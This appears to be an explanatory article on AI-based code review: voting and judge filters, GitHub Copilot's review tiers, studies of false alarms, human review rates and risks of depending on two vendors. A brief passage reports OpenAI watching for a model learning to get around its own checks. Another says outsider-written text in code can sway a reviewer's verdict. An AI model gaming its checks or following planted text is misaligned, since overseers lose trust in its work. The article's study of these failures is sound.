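### Union, vote or judge

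All these counts include every bug that either reviewer in a pair found. Developers rarely use the full combined list, called the union, because it also contains both reviewers' false alarms. In Song's experiment, roughly seven in ten of each reviewer's reports matched no planted error. A pipeline has to filter the findings before showing them, and the filtering can remove the benefit of the second vendor.

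Voting is the filter that takes the least compute, since it needs only one short model call to recognize duplicates. The software groups reports of the same problem and shows only the problems that enough reviewers reported. This works well against false alarms that occur at random. Suppose each of four reviewers has a 5% chance of raising a certain false alarm. At least one will raise it 19% of the time, but two or more will do so only 1.4% of the time. Obvious bugs still pass the filter, because a bug that each reviewer finds 90% of the time gets at least two votes in more than 99% of reviews.

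Voting works less well for difficult bugs. If each of the four reviewers has a 30% chance of finding a bug, at least one finds it 76% of the time, but two or more find it only 35% of the time. Under the vote, a report from only one reviewer counts as doubtful, whether it is a false alarm or a real bug that is hard to see.

Requiring reviewers to agree loses the most bugs when the reviewers come from two vendors. A panel of three GPT reviewers and one Claude reviewer that requires two votes discards every bug that only Claude can detect. In Song's data, Claude and GPT-5.4 together matched 85 errors, but both matched only 35 of them. Requiring both to agree would keep only those 35, fewer than either reviewer matched alone.

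GitHub illustrates the choice with a change to a Python program that caches product data. Three reviewers made three findings, which 송 describes:

- All three noticed that the code gave the cache's expiry time in seconds when the cache expected milliseconds.
- Two noticed that renaming a product left the old name in the cache.
- One warned that the program would crash if a product was missing.

The first two were real bugs. The third was a false alarm, because a file outside the change already dealt with missing products.

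| Votes required | Findings shown | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both bugs and the false alarm | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | Both bugs | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | The expiry bug | 100% | 50% |

A threshold of two votes happens to work for this change. On another change, the serious bug could be the one that only one reviewer reports, and the software has no way to detect that in advance.

A judge, another model that checks each finding, can decide by evidence instead. In the example, it can open the file outside the change, see that the program handles missing products and drop the warning. If that file had no such protection, the judge could have kept the warning even though it had only one vote. GitHub says this approach gave better findings in its experiments. Using a judge takes longer and costs more, and the judge can also reject a true finding that it does not understand.

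Checking a finding is probably easier than reviewing from scratch, since the finding already identifies a location in the code and a failure. This matters because models used as judges are not always good reviewers. GPT-6 Astra, which Copilot uses as a judge, was poor at telling correct from incorrect implementations in Cuadron and Gupta's test, but that test didn't include a specific claim for it to verify.

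Anthropic combines voting and judging when it reviews Claude Code. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, then a separate group of agents votes on each finding, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*. Because the voters assess bugs that have already been pointed out, a bug that only one agent noticed can still win enough votes. All of these agents are Claude, which also writes about 90% of the code. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by over 40%. Review was only one of several safeguards, and Anthropic did not compare Claude with another vendor's reviewer. Still, the example shows that a team can run a large project with a single vendor's models checking each other, as long as it also has tests, staged releases and people who approve the riskier changes.

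### What GitHub sells at each price

Copilot's code review now has three main tiers. GitHub's *Copilot code review effort levels are generally available* (2026) announced two of them in August: Lite for simple changes and Balanced for those that need deeper analysis. GitHub has since rebuilt both around several reviewers and added a more thorough tier called Max. The table combines details from 송 and Help Net Security.

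| Tier | Reviewers | How Copilot combines findings | Estimated recall | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four runs of GPT-5.6 Luna | Vote | 57% | About 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | Three runs of GPT-6.1 Sol | Judge (GPT-6 Astra) | 61% | About 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | Eight runs across three models | Judge | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

Balanced had the best precision, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues. Max left about two findings per review, and the others left just over one. GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including some from outside the company, but tested Max on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft. Max's recall is therefore not strictly comparable with theirs.

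Lite and Balanced use only OpenAI's models, so they provide cross-vendor review only when another vendor's model wrote the change. GitHub says it picks the best complementary combination of models it can find at each price. If so, mixing vendors apparently helped at $3 but not in these cheaper tiers, where repeated runs of one model with a good filter were better value. Other factors, such as which models were available, may also have influenced the choice.

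GitHub's figures don't show whether Max finds more bugs than the cheaper settings for the same money, because they compare one Max review with one Balanced review and one Lite review. A Max review costs as much as six or seven Balanced reviews or about 40 Lite reviews. Moving from Lite to Balanced adds four points of estimated recall for $0.99, while moving from Balanced to Max adds six points for $6.72, more than four times as much per point. GitHub intends Max for a last check before a merge, when a missed bug is about to become expensive. For teams that would rather not choose a setting, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) introduced an Adaptive setting in November that adjusts the depth of review to each pull request and gives routine changes a quick pass.

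## What does such a review leave unchecked?

Models from two vendors can still work from the same faulty request, and then agree on a program that does the wrong thing.

### Two approvals for the wrong refund

Suppose an online shop gives refunds for 14 days after delivery. A developer asks Claude to refund orders that customers cancel within 14 days and forgets to mention delivery. Claude counts from the date of the order:

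```
refund_allowed = (cancel_date - order_date) <= 14 days
```

It adds two tests, and both pass. One checks that a customer who orders on 1 March gets a refund if they cancel on 15 March, and the other checks that they don't get one if they cancel on 16 March.

A GPT model then reviews the diff in a fresh session, with the developer's exact request. It flags a real bug, that the two dates may come from different time zones, and Claude fixes it. The reviewer confirms that the code now allows exactly 14 days and reports no further blockers. But if an order from 1 March arrives on 10 March and the customer cancels on 20 March, the program counts 19 days from the order date and refuses a refund that the shop owes.

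The reviewer came from another vendor, had not seen Claude's reasoning and found a real fault, but it missed the main error. The reviewer could have asked what the 14 days count from, but nothing in the material it had showed that Claude's answer was wrong. If the repository had included a copy of the refund policy, both models could have checked the answer against it.

The usual measures of test quality would not have raised suspicion either. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, is 100%. Mutation testing makes small changes to the code and checks that a test fails. If it changes "at most 14 days" to "fewer than 14 days", the test for 15 March fails, so the tests pass this check too. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, reports that both measures can help compare models when the code is probably correct, but are less reliable for predicting whether tests will find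 bugs already in the code.

### Tests that repeat the writer's mistake

In the refund example, the developer left something out, but the model writing the code can also misinterpret a clear request and then write tests that repeat the mistake. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compares tests that models wrote from buggy code with tests they wrote from the corrected version. Only about 3% of the tests written from buggy code exposed the bug by failing on the faulty version and passing on the correct one. Buggy code also led to many more tests that passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one, and so would have rejected the repair.

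*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a model that saw the faulty code wrote a test requiring the answer "false", while the test written from the correct code required "true".

Asking the reviewer to write its own tests only partly solves this, because the reviewer has usually read the faulty code too. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers rarely wrote a test that distinguished wrong code from correct code. Writing the tests from a prose description of the code doesn't remove the problem, since the description still comes from the code.

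Writing the tests from the request helps more, but such tests can still miss most faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received a description of the intended behaviour and inputs known to trigger the faults, yet the resulting tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code.

Some errors depend on facts outside the project. If a library changed a default setting after both models' training data ended, both may approve a call that relies on the old default. A reviewer that can search the current documentation may catch the error if something prompts it to check.

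Other errors appear only in real use. A database query that is instant on a hundred test records may take minutes on ten million, and a shop may sell its last item twice when two customers order at the same moment. A reviewer that can run code will find some of these problems, but whichever company trained it, it seldom has the live system's data and traffic.

### When the reviewer rejects correct code

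Missing information also causes false alarms, because a model that doesn't know what the developer wanted may invent a requirement. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. The models judged whether each solution met the written requirement without running any code. Jin and Chen asked for the verdict alone, the verdict with an explanation, and the verdict with an explanation and a fix for any rejected code.

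The table shows how much correct code the models rejected on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

| Reviewer | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

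All five models rejected more correct code when they also had to supply a fix, as many review tools require. The stricter instructions did help the models catch more bugs. On MBPP, a larger set of tasks, asking GPT-4o for both an explanation and a fix cut the number of buggy solutions it accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct solutions it rejected from 184 to 451. That is roughly 14 more false alarms for each extra bug caught.

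Nearly half of the mistaken rejections were for supposedly faulty logic, often without an example that would show the fault. Most of the others were based on an invented requirement, a misreading of a real one, or a supposed boundary error, such as "less than" in place of "at most". These four reasons were the main ones for all five models, so changing vendor is unlikely to eliminate them, although two models may reject different code for these reasons.

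Even when a reviewer is right to reject code, its explanation may lead the writer to repair the wrong part. When the models correctly rejected buggy code, their explanations described the visible failure correctly at least 91% of the time, but identified the type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the tasks.

Jin and Chen reduced the false alarms by running both the original code and the reviewer's fix. They kept the original if both passed the tests and behaved the same, or if only the fix failed. They upheld the rejection if only the original failed. If both failed, the reviewer could reconsider up to twice. On HumanEval, this cut the average share of correct code that the models rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%. The share of buggy code they accepted rose slightly across all three sets of tasks, by at most 2.5 percentage points.

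That method depended on tests that came with the tasks, and a new feature has no tests until someone writes them. The models were also old and the functions were short, but the newer GPT-6 Astra had the same problem, rejecting more than half of the correct implementations in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. False alarms matter most in pipelines that act on them automatically, where they can lead to regressions like those Xiang and colleagues recorded.

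### What developers do with the comments

Developers often disagree with AI reviewers on real projects too. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines 31,073 comments that received a reply, all made by the review bot CodeRabbit in 239 public projects between September 2023 and September 2025. GPT-5.1 sorted most of the replies, after its answers on a sample of 297 had largely matched the researchers' own.

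| Developer's response | Share of comments with a reply |
|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion | 36.4% |
| Discussed it with a colleague | 7.3% |
| Rejected it as a false alarm | 24.4% |
| Rejected it because the code was a deliberate compromise | 13.3% |
| Rejected it as a matter of preference | 10.3% |
| Rejected it as outside the scope of the change | 5.7% |
| Rejected it as already dealt with | 2.6% |

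Rejections add up to 56.3%, but fewer than half of them were false alarms. In one case, CodeRabbit flagged missing error handling, and the developer answered that the code was a prototype and didn't need it. The comment was reasonable, but only the developer knew the code was a prototype.

Giving the reviewer access to more files would have prevented few of the false alarms. Lin and colleagues attribute only 10% of them to code in other files that the reviewer could not access, 43% to misreading the code under review, and another 43% to misunderstanding how the system worked. For example, the reviewer warned of an endless loop that could not occur because the server determined when to stop.

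These percentages describe a small and unusual part of the bot's work. CodeRabbit left 332,693 comments in these projects, and developers replied to fewer than one in ten. The table leaves out developers who fixed a bug or ignored a bad comment without replying. The tool also seems to have improved, since the accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month.

Filtering out bad comments in advance is difficult. The best small model that Lin and colleagues trained on past replies flagged 87% of the comments that developers rejected, but developers had not rejected about a third of the comments it flagged. Its F1 score was 76%. A filter that flagged every comment would have scored about 72%, because developers rejected most comments.

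OpenAI reduces false alarms by having its reviewer comment less. Trębacz and colleagues distinguish this reviewer from the automated checks OpenAI uses when training a model to write code. Oversensitivity is acceptable in a training check, which may also have extra information about the task. A reviewer in daily use has to infer what the developer wanted, often from an incomplete description.

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex changes. Shared blind spots might explain the lower figure, but differences between the two groups of pull requests might also explain it. OpenAI did not try another vendor's reviewer.

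Trębacz and colleagues also watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. A second vendor might help, because a model that had learned to pass OpenAI's checks would not necessarily pass Anthropic's.

If a reviewer reports only the problems it is confident about, a clean review is hard to interpret. The reviewer may have found nothing wrong, or it may have found evidence too weak to report. Suppose 20 of 100 changes contain a bug, and the reviewer catches 12 of them without raising any false alarms. The other 88 changes get a clean review, but 8 of them still contain a bug. A clean review therefore lowers the risk of a bug from 20% to about 9%, which is useful but far from a guarantee.

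### Do people still look?

Someone else has to catch the remaining bugs, and public records show only roughly how often a person tries. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The table covers projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests.

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
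|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71.08% | 65.48% |
| Reviewed only by agents (share of those reviewed) | 57.63% | 52.93% |
| Reviewed only by people (share of those reviewed) | 8.08% | 25.21% |
| Reviewed by both (share of those reviewed) | 34.29% | 21.86% |
| With visible human participation (share of all) | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Agents seem to do much of the reviewing in these projects whoever wrote the code. The figure for human-written changes is nearly as high as the 57.63% for agent-written ones, and people took a visible part in about 30% of each group. The 57.63% by itself therefore isn't good evidence that people have stopped reading what agents write.

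These records don't show whether a maintainer read a change before merging it without comment, so the share of changes that nobody read may be much lower than 57.63%. A comment doesn't prove careful reading either. Duma and colleagues count "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, and 26% of the human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

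*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common in their projects. Many felt that pull request authors were passing work on to them, and one called it unfair when an author saves ten minutes and the reviewer loses an hour.

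Passing the automated tests was not enough for many respondents to accept a change. For a change that claimed to reorganize code without altering its behaviour, 52% said they would probably accept a human-written version without further explanation, but only 20% said the same of an AI-written one. The gap may overstate the effect of AI authorship because the question about AI code always came second and was worded slightly differently. Respondents also described generated tests that could never fail and calls to functions that did not exist.

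Survey respondents wanted a person to be responsible for the change. About 42% would not begin a review without evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and several said they ask who will own it after the merge. Of the 200 who described a change in how they review, 125 mentioned checking tests, running the code or similar scrutiny, while only 18 mentioned using AI to help. These are self-reports, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more careful than most reviewers.

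Cross-vendor review can move some of the work of checking code back to the author. A developer who has GPT review Claude's code and addresses the findings before opening a pull request leaves fewer problems for a colleague to catch. But if the developer merely forwards what the two models produced, the colleague still has nobody who can explain the change or take responsibility for it.

### Depending on two companies

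A cross-vendor review sends the diff, along with any project files the reviewer opens, to a second company. A business that has already checked how Anthropic stores and uses its code must do the same for OpenAI, and its contracts with customers may not allow the second transfer. The reviewer also reads text that an outsider may have written, such as a comment in a third-party library, and that text can influence its verdict.

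The two vendors usually compete, which can make access to their models less dependable. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced a plan to stop supplying models to Cursor, proposing 12 November as the date, and to give it no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service.

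Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic and that the companies were in talks. Anthropic said it would continue to supply Claude, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Developers could still use OpenAI's models in other ways, such as with their own OpenAI account key or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

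Most teams could therefore have managed the disruption. But a team that used Claude to write code and GPT to review it inside Cursor still had to plan for losing its reviewer over a dispute unrelated to its code. If a reviewer becomes unavailable, the pipeline should mark changes as "not reviewed" instead of sending them without notice to another model from the vendor whose model wrote them.

The same dispute gives a reason to doubt that separate companies train fully separate models. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models. A review of GPT's code by xAI's Grok may therefore be less independent than it appears, though the size of any effect is unknown.

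### What other checks add

Other checks work differently, so they can catch errors that two models reading the same diff both miss, but none of them catches the refund error automatically.

| Check | What it adds | Effect on the refund error |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Show what the code does with particular inputs | Catch it only if someone includes a late delivery and knows the right answer |
| Static analysis | Finds known faulty patterns without running the code | None, because the date calculation is valid |
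| Formal proof | Shows that the code meets a specification for every input the specification covers | Proves the wrong rule correct if the specification counts from the order date |
| Human review | Brings in knowledge of what the business wants | Catches it if the reader knows the refund policy |

Static analysis usually applies fixed rules, so its results don't vary between runs on the same code. It works well alongside a model. CodeRabbit, for example, gives its reviewer the output of more than 25 static analyzers.

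Formal proof offers the most certainty. A program called a verifier checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* (2025) argues that this suits AI well, because the verifier rejects a wrong proof however convincing it sounds, and nobody has to read a proof that the verifier has accepted. People still have to check that the specification describes what the business needs, because the proof doesn't show this. Writing a precise specification takes effort, so proof makes most sense for small parts of a program where mistakes are expensive, such as the calculation of payments.

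Human reviewers are less useful for finding bugs than many developers expect. Lin and colleagues cite a Microsoft figure that only about 15% of human reviews identify a possible defect. Most of the rest concern how easy the code will be to understand and change later. By contrast, 76% of CodeRabbit's comments concerned what the code does. A team that replaces its human reviewers with a model may therefore find more bugs but lose much of the feedback on maintainability.

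### Is an imperfect reviewer better than none?

Despite these limits, an imperfect reviewer is probably better than none for a developer who would otherwise merge the code unread. In the invented example above, the review catches 12 of 20 faulty changes, and the other eight do no more harm than they would have without a review. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI later needed bug fixes, though they give no figures and the improvement may have other causes.

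The reply is weaker when the AI review replaces human review. Suppose a human reviewer would also have caught 12 of the 20 faulty changes. If that person stops reading changes because the AI found no problems, 8 faulty changes get through, and the team loses a reader who might have known the refund policy. If the person keeps reading and the two reviewers miss bugs independently, only 3.2 get through on average. The real figure would probably be higher, because some bugs are hard for both to catch.

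A team that can't read everything can have models look for mistakes in the code while a person confirms what the program is supposed to do, preferably before either model starts work. For the refund rule, that person needs to ask whoever owns the policy one question: if an order placed on 1 March arrives on 10 March, can the customer still cancel it on 20 March?
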